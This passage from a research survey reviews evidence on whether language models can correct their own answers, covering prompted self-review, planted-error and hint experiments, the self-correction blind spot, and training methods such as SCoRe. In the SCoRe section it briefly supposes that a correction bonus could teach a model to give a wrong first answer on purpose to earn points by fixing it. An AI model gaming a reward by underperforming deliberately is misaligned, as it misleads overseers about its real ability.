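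| Task (100 problems each) | One answer | GPT-4 as its own checker | Exact checker says only "wrong" | Exact checker gives first error | 15 fresh attempts, exact checker | 25 fresh attempts, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

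Self-review lowered the score on three of the four tasks. In a separate test of its checking, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. In the models of the previous section, rejecting correct attempts mostly lengthened the search. In this experiment it did more harm, because the loop stopped after 15 rounds and returned the last attempt, by which time a correct early solution had been replaced.

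When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, it accepted 4% of the correct ones and 6.5% of the incorrect ones, so the colourings it approved were slightly less likely to be correct than those it rejected. Its written criticisms mentioned links that did not exist in the network. In Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

Blocksworld was the exception, with self-review raising GPT-4's score from 40% to 55%. GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans there, although it accepted 19% of incorrect ones. This is evidence against the claim that models can never check their own plans. However, GPT-4's failure on the disguised version of Blocksworld suggests that this ability depended on familiar wording.

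With the exact checker, scores rose on all four tasks, and fresh attempts kept most of the gain. Fresh attempts also took less compute, since their prompts did not grow with every failure. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback mattered little and that the improvement came mainly from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Their Blocksworld results don't fit this conclusion well. GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the checker reported the first error, compared with 60% when the checker reported only that the answer was wrong and 72% with 25 fresh attempts. Specific feedback was clearly useful on this task, the only one where the model could make sense of it.

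### The state of the evidence in 2024

Reviewing these results, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models can improve their best possible first answers unaided on general tasks, but good evidence that they can do so with reliable outside feedback. They found too few fair comparisons to tell whether the final answers beat what other methods achieve with similar computation. They also found that models could improve their own work after large-scale training for that purpose, which is different from prompting them to do so.

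Several earlier studies had reported success without addressing any of these questions. In studies of harmful text, for example, researchers asked a model to remove offensive content when revising but had never asked it to avoid such content in its first answer. Kamoi and colleagues also said that studies reporting negative results should use strong review prompts. Most studies had used very simple ones, which may explain some of the early failure.

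They listed tasks with easily verified answers, such as Game of 24, among the promising exceptions, and expected self-correction to work about as well there as with an outside tool. GPT-4's fall from 5% to 3% on Game of 24 contradicts this. A check that is easy in principle helps only if the model carries it out accurately, and GPT-4 did not do so often enough in 2023.

### Newer models on problems that are easy to check

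Newer models seem to have closed much of this gap. In June 2026 Stav and colleagues tested self-review on satisfiability problems, expert-level questions, word games and the BBEH reasoning benchmark. Scores pooled across five models rose on every benchmark.

The largest gains were on satisfiability problems. In these, the model is given a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x15 is false", and has to make each variable true or false so that every condition is met. One example has 19 variables and 40 conditions. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires reading down the list. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

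Stav and colleagues report that self-review broke (changed from correct to incorrect) at most 2.1% of all answers on these problems and up to 13.25% on harder general benchmarks. The table converts their counts to fix and break rates. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, here restricted to multiple choice.

| Model | Satisfiability: fix / break | BBEH multiple choice: fix / break | HLE: fix / break |
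|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 0.5% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 0.7% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2.5 Pro on HLE) | 100% / 0% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

On satisfiability problems, the models fixed at least half of their wrong answers and changed almost no right ones to wrong ones. GPT-4 had earlier rejected nearly every correct colouring of a network, a similar kind of problem. The satisfiability results are hard to explain with the retrieval argument, which predicts no advantage from easy checking.

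On HLE, the same procedure led four of the five models to change more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their scores still rose because they had few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 22 of 200 questions right, then changed 17 of those to wrong answers but corrected 22 others. The four models' first scores were 10% to 17%, about what guessing might give, so they seem to have been drawing new answers more than finding errors. The fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, started at 34% and gained only about one point.

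Claude Haiku 4.5 also got worse at Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its clue in 99% of turns, so it was hardly reviewing them.

In all of these comparisons, self-review took two or three calls to the model, while the baseline was a single answer generated with the randomness turned off. Stav and colleagues did not test a majority vote over three separate answers, so their results can't show that review is a better use of the extra calls.

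Some of the BBEH gain may also come from longer reasoning, because the later prompts explicitly invited reasoning and the first did not. The first prompt told the model to act as an answering engine and specified only the format of its final answer. The revision prompt included the line "You may think step by step". Stav and colleagues say they checked the prompts for fairness, and the later prompts added no facts about the problem.

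This also complicates their explanation of which tasks benefit. They had two strong models rate the BBEH sub-tasks, and found larger gains on those rated as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65) or as needing more reasoning (0.54). Scores rose 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell 4 points on film recommendations. But a prompt to think step by step would help most on reasoning-heavy tasks, even without a first answer to review. The satisfiability result is less affected by this problem because its first prompt did ask the model to analyse the formula, although only the review prompt told it to go through the conditions one at a time.

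### Mixed results from open models

In a broader test, the effect of revision varied with the model, task and prompt. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) had 29 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, answer three kinds of question and then revise their answers. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

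Results for individual models varied widely. On Corr2Cause, revision raised one Qwen coding model's score from 56% to 84% and lowered another's from 82% to 40%. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43%, correcting 381 wrong answers and spoiling 44 right ones. The model normally solves most of these problems, so the first prompt or the required answer format had probably lowered its initial score. Huang and colleagues found the same fault in the constrained-writing task.

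Zhang compared five review prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, using the same first answers for each prompt. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral prompt, which told the model to keep its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. When prompts encouraged switching more strongly, the number of right answers made wrong rose more than the number of wrong answers corrected. A cautious enough rule can also make review useless. When OLMo-3-7B was told to keep its answer by default on GSM8K, review neither corrected nor spoiled any answers, and its score stayed at 533 out of 1,319.

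One remedy is to revise only the answers likely to improve. Zhang trained a small program to predict whether revision would help, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. But the Qwen coding model that had gained 28 points on Corr2Cause gained nothing with selective revision. These selection results are tentative because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the training and test questions were separate.

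### Are a stronger model's errors harder to fix?

Gemini 3 Pro's small gains could mean that it had few errors left, or that its remaining errors were harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a January 2026 study, calls the second idea the "error depth hypothesis". The study tested three older models on 500 harder GSM8K problems each. DeepSeek, the most accurate, fixed 17% of its errors, compared with 27% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for Claude 3 Haiku.

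The sample is too small to establish this. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% for its correction rate. The other models made 168 and 148 errors. At their average rate, DeepSeek would have fixed about eight, so the claim depends on a difference of about three answers. The models also classified their own errors as slips or deeper misunderstandings, and nobody checked those labels by hand. Because the study retested only wrong answers, it didn't measure how often review makes correct answers wrong, and it can't show whether review would have raised any model's overall score.

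Newer results from Stav and colleagues are mixed on this point. On BBEH questions with written answers, Gemini 3 Pro fixed 9% of its errors, the lowest rate of the five models. On the multiple-choice questions, it fixed 25%, the second-highest rate. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is still weak.

The January study shows that detecting an error is different from fixing it. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong when researchers asked whether they were correct, but it corrected 29% when asked to check and revise them. Some of those corrections were presumably just second attempts that happened to be right.

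### Repeated failures in open-ended writing

In *Illusions of reflection* (October 2025), Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test made of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each submitted question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy an existing test item. The models had to invent questions in half of the sessions and supply existing trick questions from outside the test in the other half.

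The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44% after a second attempt. But of the 567 retries that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the original. These repeated failures made up about 60% of all retries, including the successful ones. A few kinds of failure were so common that 75% of the failed retries would have matched the original by chance. The observed rate was about 11 points higher, which is well beyond what luck would produce.

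The models had outside help from three language models that acted as judges. The software told each model which of its questions the judges had rejected. In three of the four versions of the retry, the model also got advice that it had written itself after trying to explain the failure. In the fourth, it had to replace the rejected questions without this advice. Accepted questions stayed as they were, so the break rate had to be zero. The judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

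Even with this help, much of the gain seems to come from trying again. When the task was to invent questions, 17% of first attempts passed, compared with about 13% of retries. When the task was to find existing trick questions, retries did better than first attempts, 44% against 29%, perhaps because each rejection rules out a candidate. Explaining the failure helped slightly more than the other versions, but written instructions and keywords did no better than a plain retry.

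A model can write a fluent review without catching its error. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading over a pond and stated that the riddle was not part of the test, although it is one of the standard items. On the retry, the model defended its choice and submitted the riddle again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's items correctly when asked, so o4-mini had access to the relevant fact but did not use it in its review.

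Small models can fail with even more help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was shown the correct answer to every question it had missed and wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer. A second attempt with the hint raised average accuracy by only 4.4 points. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan reason that a model that can't explain its mistake when shown the answer is unlikely to find the mistake without the answer. This is reasonable for models of that size, but the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

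### How far "cannot self-correct" still holds

The 2023 claim is no longer true as a general statement. Five models improved their answers to satisfiability problems without outside information, and four of them changed fewer than 1% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Weak initial prompts, which accounted for earlier successes, can't easily explain such a low rate. A model that keeps nearly all its correct answers while changing at least half of its wrong ones must be able to tell them apart.

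A narrower version of the claim still has good support. On questions without an explicit list of conditions to check, review often changes right answers to wrong ones, and most of the open models lost accuracy on simple reading questions. None of the positive results for prompted self-review described here beat a majority vote or several fresh attempts on the same budget. Kamoi and colleagues' third question is therefore still as open as it was in 2024. A fair test would allow full reasoning in the first prompt, then compare one answer followed by two rounds of review with a majority vote over the same number of calls.

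The clearest success, checking answers to satisfiability problems, has limited practical value because a short program can do it perfectly and almost instantly. The evidence for self-review is weakest on questions that no program can check, where it would be most useful.

Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in these experiments, gained little from reviewing its answers on BBEH. For every 1,000 multiple-choice questions, it corrected 40 wrong answers but changed 29 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 11 for three times as many calls. Because 84% of its first answers were right, changing just 3% of those to wrong ones offset most of its corrections. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer at the frontier, and later models may well review their work better.

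## Experiments with planted errors and near-perfect hints

A correction can fail because the model misses the error, misidentifies the faulty step, or gets sound advice and doesn't follow it. With the faulty median function from the first section, a model could approve the code, identify the sorting as the problem, or be told to average the two middle numbers and still write code that returns only one of them. Researchers can't distinguish these cases in an ordinary self-review experiment, since each ends with a wrong answer. To separate them, researchers plant a known error, or they supply one missing piece of information and check whether the correction then succeeds.

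### Locating the faulty step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and fixing them as separate skills. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, and had the first wrong step in each labelled. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special expertise labelled the solutions for four of the tasks, and they almost always agreed with one another.

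The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, gave the mistake's location or correctly reported no mistake for 53% of the solutions when the prompts asked about each step separately. Asking about every step led models to report more mistakes in solutions that had none, probably because each extra question is another chance for a false alarm.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, Tyen and colleagues gave it the mistake's true location. The software kept the steps before the mistake, had the model rewrite the faulty step until it differed from the original (up to eight tries), and let the model finish the solution. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen location.

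| Task | Fix rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, true location | Break rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Completing bracket sequences | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Giving the model the true location of the error multiplied the fix rate by 1.7 to 3.5. But more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, so the paper's title overstates the result when it says models "can correct them". The procedure also broke some right answers, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. On tracking shuffled objects, the balance point, Upp, is 87%, the starting score at which fixed and broken answers cancel out. Tyen and colleagues calculate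 that the procedure would raise a score of 50% to 69% but lower a score of 99% to 93%.

PaLM 2 could pass this test by writing something different at the right place, without understanding its mistake. The 2026 paper *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* makes this objection, pointing out that continuing from a correct beginning takes the same abilities as writing the solution in the first place. The experiment still establishes that knowing the location of an error is valuable, and that the models of 2023 often could not find it themselves.

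A location also has to be fairly accurate to be useful. When Tyen and colleagues mixed true locations with wrong ones, the fix rate exceeded the break rate on most tasks once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right. Giving a model a bad location can be worse than giving it none. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* had models name the faulty step themselves, then gave them that location as a hint. With the hints, GPT-3.5's fix rate fell from 27% to 15%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. DeepSeek fixed eight of its 30 errors with the hints and five without, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the hints hurt every model.

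Newer models locate errors better but still not reliably. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the individual steps of agents that use tools, Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged 82% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 66% of the time. Scores like this can be slightly too harsh, because which step counts as the first wrong one is partly a matter of judgement. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes a GPT-4-based tutor that explained a trigonometry mistake correctly but got no credit because it named step 3 and the human label was step 2.

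Some of the difficulty comes from how models write out their reasoning. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tested eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, which wrote one step at a time, with a single calculation or deduction in each. An oracle then revealed only that the final answer was wrong. The model had to name the first bad step, and the software restarted it from that point. Models corrected 34% more wrong solutions this way than when they saw the same reasoning as continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage. Numbering the steps requires no training.

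### The same error in the model's reply and in the user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, examined whether models overlook errors in their own text that they would catch in someone else's. The simplest example asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the software writes "The answer is 3." into the model's reply and lets the model continue. The model ends its turn without adding anything. In the other version, the user's message contains the question and the claim that the answer is 3. The model replies that this is incorrect and that the answer is 2. The model evidently knows enough to correct the error, so ignorance can't explain its failure to correct it in the first version.

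Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

In the 1 + 1 example, the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, so its blind spot is 1 − 0/1, or 100%. A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in users' messages and 20 of the same 100 in its own replies has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't show how many errors a model corrects. A model that corrects 2 of 100 errors in users' messages and 1 of 100 in its own replies has a blind spot of only 50%, although its main problem is that it corrects very few errors in either place.

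Tsui tested 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, using trivial questions, school mathematics with planted errors, and harder mathematics with errors that other models had made. The blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning these models corrected errors in their own replies about a third as often as the same errors in a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models for which outsiders could write the start of a reply, had a blind spot of 41%.

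Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would take it from 64.5% to about 7%. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time without the word and 90% with it, almost level with DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained for reasoning. This is strong evidence that the models could already correct many of these errors, but weaker evidence that adding "Wait" would help in practice. Every text in the test contained an error, so the models had no right answers to change to wrong ones, whereas asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy in the FlipFlop experiment.

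Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the example replies commonly used to train chat models, the median reply contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning transcripts, the medians are 30 and 170. Training the small model Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 reasoning transcripts cut its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of these transcripts were not about mathematics, yet the improvement carried over to the mathematical tests, which suggests that the model learned a habit of correcting itself more than it gained new knowledge. Reasoning models had blind spots close to zero, and some were negative.

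Tsui also examined the internal activity of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it differed consistently depending on whether an error was in the user's text or the model's own. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user text made the models correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" barely shifted the activity in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

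All of these figures depend on planted errors, and Tsui warns that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in use. Models can often recognise planted errors, but their natural errors may well reflect something they don't know. Tsui tested this by taking errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showing them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to correct those errors but had not used it. Relabelling alone would therefore do little for most natural mistakes.

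A later experiment suggests that whether a model rejects an error can depend on where the error appears to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted false claims such as "5 × 16 = 96" in models' reasoning and asked the models to audit it. They then repeated each claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 pairings of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning hardly helped, so the gain did not come just from drawing attention to it.

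The final answers barely changed, however. Models had often worked out the correct value without mentioning the wrong one, which counts as a failure when only explicit rejections are scored as successes. With only 30 problems per pairing, Chen and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate improvement in the answers. DeepSeek-R1 rejected every planted claim under every label, which fits Tsui's finding that the blind spot mostly affects models without reasoning training.

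### Recovering from a damaged solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar experiment in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model alter a detail, and returned the text for the first model to finish. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated the overtime pay with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the figure.

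| Model | School mathematics: intact / altered | Competition mathematics: intact / altered |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% / 11% | 59% / 18% |
| Nemo 12B | 88% / 9% | 45% / 14% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91% / 12% | 58% / 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% / 43% | 75% / 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95% / 42% | 85% / 54% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95% / 66% | 86% / 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96% / 89% | 92% / 90% |

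The larger ordinary models often recovered from the planted errors, getting about half as many answers right as they did without them. The three smallest models rarely recovered on school mathematics. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may have been easy to spot. In the overtime problem, for instance, rereading the question is enough to find the mistake.

These results conflict less with Tsui's than the two titles suggest. Llama 3.3 70B had a blind spot of 69% on Tsui's school mathematics problems, so it corrected its own errors about 31% as often as it corrected a user's. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, it reached the right answer 45% as often with the planted error as without. The two percentages have different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable, but in both experiments the model sometimes corrected itself and more often failed to.

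Recovery also depends on whose writing style the text is in. On school mathematics, QwQ's score fell from 66% to 24% when the damaged beginning came from another model. Silver and colleagues suggest that training had tied QwQ's checking to its own writing style. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also reports that changes in style, not only errors, can impair recovery in reasoning models.

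### Hints from a helper that has the answer

If a model knows that its answer is wrong and gets good advice about why, the remaining question is whether it can use the advice. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave five models up to ten rounds of feedback on each problem, with all earlier attempts and comments in the prompt. The loop stopped as soon as the answer was right. They compared three grades of feedback:

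- a bare statement that the answer was wrong;
- comments that the model wrote on its own attempt after seeing the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution;
- comments from a separate helper model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the same information.

The software masked the final answer if it appeared in the comments, so the model still had to work it out.

Better feedback clearly improved results. With the helper's comments, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, scored 73.3% on the AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems and 96.5% on the GPQA science questions. These scores were 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

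But the gains came mostly in the first two to four rounds and then slowed. Jiang and colleagues compared each model's score with what it would have reached by making full use of the feedback, allowing for cases where the feedback was poor. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 points short of this level on AIME 2024, or about five to seven of its 30 problems, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell short both with and without extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before answering.

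Sometimes the models failed to use even the simplest feedback. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that eliminated each rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt at the latest. Maverick, told only that its answer was wrong, was still at about 86% accuracy after ten rounds. On other multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues saw models keep returning to one or two options that had already been rejected. This is a form of anchoring, and in small models even an error message can fail to prevent it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models never produced a certain faulty tool call word for word until the transcript contained the call and its error message, after which they produced it 19% of the time.

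Jiang and colleagues checked several explanations for the plateau:

- **Overconfidence.** Models were no less likely to correct answers that they had given with high confidence, as measured by the probabilities they assigned to their own words.
- **Familiarity.** Accuracy after feedback showed no consistent link to how often people looked up the subject on Wikipedia, a rough guide to how much the model had read about it in training.
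- **Length.** Problems that needed more reasoning steps were not noticeably more resistant.
- **Unusually stubborn questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

These tests make the simple explanations less likely but don't identify the cause. When the software forced variety by drawing 25 answers in each round and discarding those already rejected, scores rose but stayed below the attainable level. Increasing the randomness of the answers alone did little.

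OpenAI's o4-mini classified why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the problems it never solved, and in a sample its labels matched human reviewers' labels 96% of the time. Depending on the dataset and setting, it attributed 63% to 100% of the failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not incorporate it. This category is too broad to be called "resistance", because it includes both cases where the model ignores a correct hint and cases where it tries to follow the hint but can't do the algebra. The second kind of failure must be fairly common on AIME problems.

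In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortfall in Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 on hard mathematics, programming and puzzles. A helper with access to the solution gave hints over several turns, but all the models still left many problems unsolved. GPT-5 gained more from the hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even on a mathematics set where their initial scores were almost equal. This suggests that using advice is partly a separate skill from solving problems unaided.

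More detailed feedback doesn't always help. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of a set of planning puzzles with its best combination of prompt and hints. With a different prompt, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative.

### Feedback that states the remedy

Models do much better with feedback that explains how to fix the problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to plant four kinds of error in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult user requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. For example, a database command to delete inactive accounts might lose its condition and delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the simulated user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then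 revised each answer once, with or without that feedback.

Feedback raised the share of planted errors resolved from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B, although another table in the paper lists the gain for Qwen3-8B as 32 percentage points rather than 35. With feedback from real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These results are less certain because the model that judged whether an issue was resolved agreed only weakly with human reviewers on real conversations, though it agreed well with them on planted errors.

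These findings are compatible with *Feedback Friction* because the tasks differed. Jiang and colleagues hid the answer and set problems that were hard for the models to solve at all. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted small errors in otherwise good answers, and their most detailed feedback described how to fix them. Even so, Qwen3-8B left about a fifth of the errors in place after receiving that feedback.

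The researchers also tried weaker feedback on 400 of the altered answers. Each level of feedback gives the model one more piece of information it might be missing, so the experiment comes close to testing whether the model can notice, locate and fix the same errors.

| Feedback | Errors resolved by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors resolved by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That a problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
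| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling Qwen3-8B that a problem existed raised its score by about 10 points, telling it what the problem was added another 6, and giving it the remedy added another 15. The small model therefore failed more often for lack of a remedy than for lack of a warning. For Gemini 3 Flash, each step added about 3 points, or a dozen answers, which is too little to rank the steps. It resolved most of the planted errors without feedback, so such errors are no longer a very demanding test for a good model.

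Difficulty in finding errors is the best supported of the three failures, because it shows up with models' natural mistakes and persists in the models of 2026. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models, from weak to frontier, check solutions to hard physics questions without being given the answer. Their average balanced accuracy was 64%, where guessing gives 50%. The blind spot for a model's own text is well established for planted errors, but the share of natural errors it has been shown to explain is small, and it largely disappears with reasoning training. The failure to use advice also occurs, at least in models up to GPT-5, but it is still unclear how much of it comes from models sticking to their own answers and how much from the problems being too hard.

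## Models trained to correct themselves, and what their reasoning transcripts show

Most of the experiments so far took a finished model and varied its prompt. Developers can also change the model itself by rewarding it during training for fixing its own mistakes. This works to a degree, but much of the benefit comes from better first answers rather than better corrections.

### Why copying recorded corrections fails

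The obvious way to teach correction is to train a model to imitate examples of it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at Google DeepMind before developing an alternative called SCoRe. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition problems from MATH, then told it there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. They built training sets from the model's own output, either by keeping transcripts in which it fixed a wrong answer or by pairing a wrong answer with a right one to the same problem. The table gives fix and break rates calculated from their counts.

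| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
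| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

A model trained only on successful corrections had no examples of right answers to leave alone, and it changed a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding such examples fixed this, but the model then rarely corrected its wrong answers. In one case it never changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*.

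The other problem is that training changes the model's mistakes, so they soon stop matching the recorded ones. As the model trained on the pairs, it got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting the answers it was now producing.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The program needs the answer key only during training. The model always trains on its current mistakes, which eliminates the drift problem.

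A model trained to correct itself can fall into behaviour collapse, in which it gives its best possible first answer and then repeats it. On the training problems, this can score just as well as learning to improve a poor first answer. When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second answers, both attempts improved together and the model mostly stopped changing its answer.

They got round this in two stages. In the first, they reward right second answers but penalise the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. It cannot earn more by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to improve on what it wrote. In the second stage they reward both attempts and add a bonus to the second:

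bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, the model gains an extra 2 points for fixing a wrong answer, loses 2 for breaking a right one, and gets no bonus for leaving the answer as it was. In principle, a bonus like this could teach a model to give a wrong answer first so that it can earn points by correcting it. That does not seem to have happened on MATH, where first answers improved, but on HumanEval the accuracy of first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%.

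The paper reports self-correction gains of 15.6% on MATH and 9.1% on HumanEval. These figures are percentage-point improvements in the change in accuracy between first and second answers. On MATH, revision went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4, so most of the 15.6-point gain came from no longer making answers worse. On HumanEval, the gain from revising rose from 3.0 points to 12.2. By the formula from the second section, the balance point on MATH moved from 24% to 86%, if the rates hold in later rounds. That forecast is not reliable, because Kumar and colleagues trained only for a single revision.

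A stricter baseline, the same model trained by reinforcement learning to give one good answer, scored 61.8% on MATH. SCoRe's second answer scored 2.6 points higher but required an extra call. Still, SCoRe beat a majority vote that used the same number of solutions, which none of the prompted methods in the earlier sections did. With 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers that had each been revised once raised it by 10.5. Later methods also use reinforcement learning but differ in other ways. S²R, for example, separates checking from correcting, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

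### Models that reconsider before they answer

SCoRe's model revises its answer when prompted. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also produced *reasoning models*, such as DeepSeek-R1, which reconsider unprompted within a single response. The model writes a long transcript, a program compares the final answer with the answer key, and training reinforces whatever text led to a correct answer. Although the reward does not depend on whether the transcript contains corrections, these models' transcripts contain many remarks like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", and the blind spot that Tsui measured nearly disappears.

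The first answer a user sees may be the model's fifth or sixth. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B states an answer about seven times per transcript, and Mistral's Magistral Small more than nine times. Asking such a model to check its work adds one more check to the many it has already made, which may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro gained so little from review on BBEH.

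Those counts come from *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether this reconsidering helps. The researchers collected 3,427 transcripts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that stated an answer to the question, and human reviewers agreed with about 94% of a sample of its marks. The researchers counted everything after the first such line as reflection.

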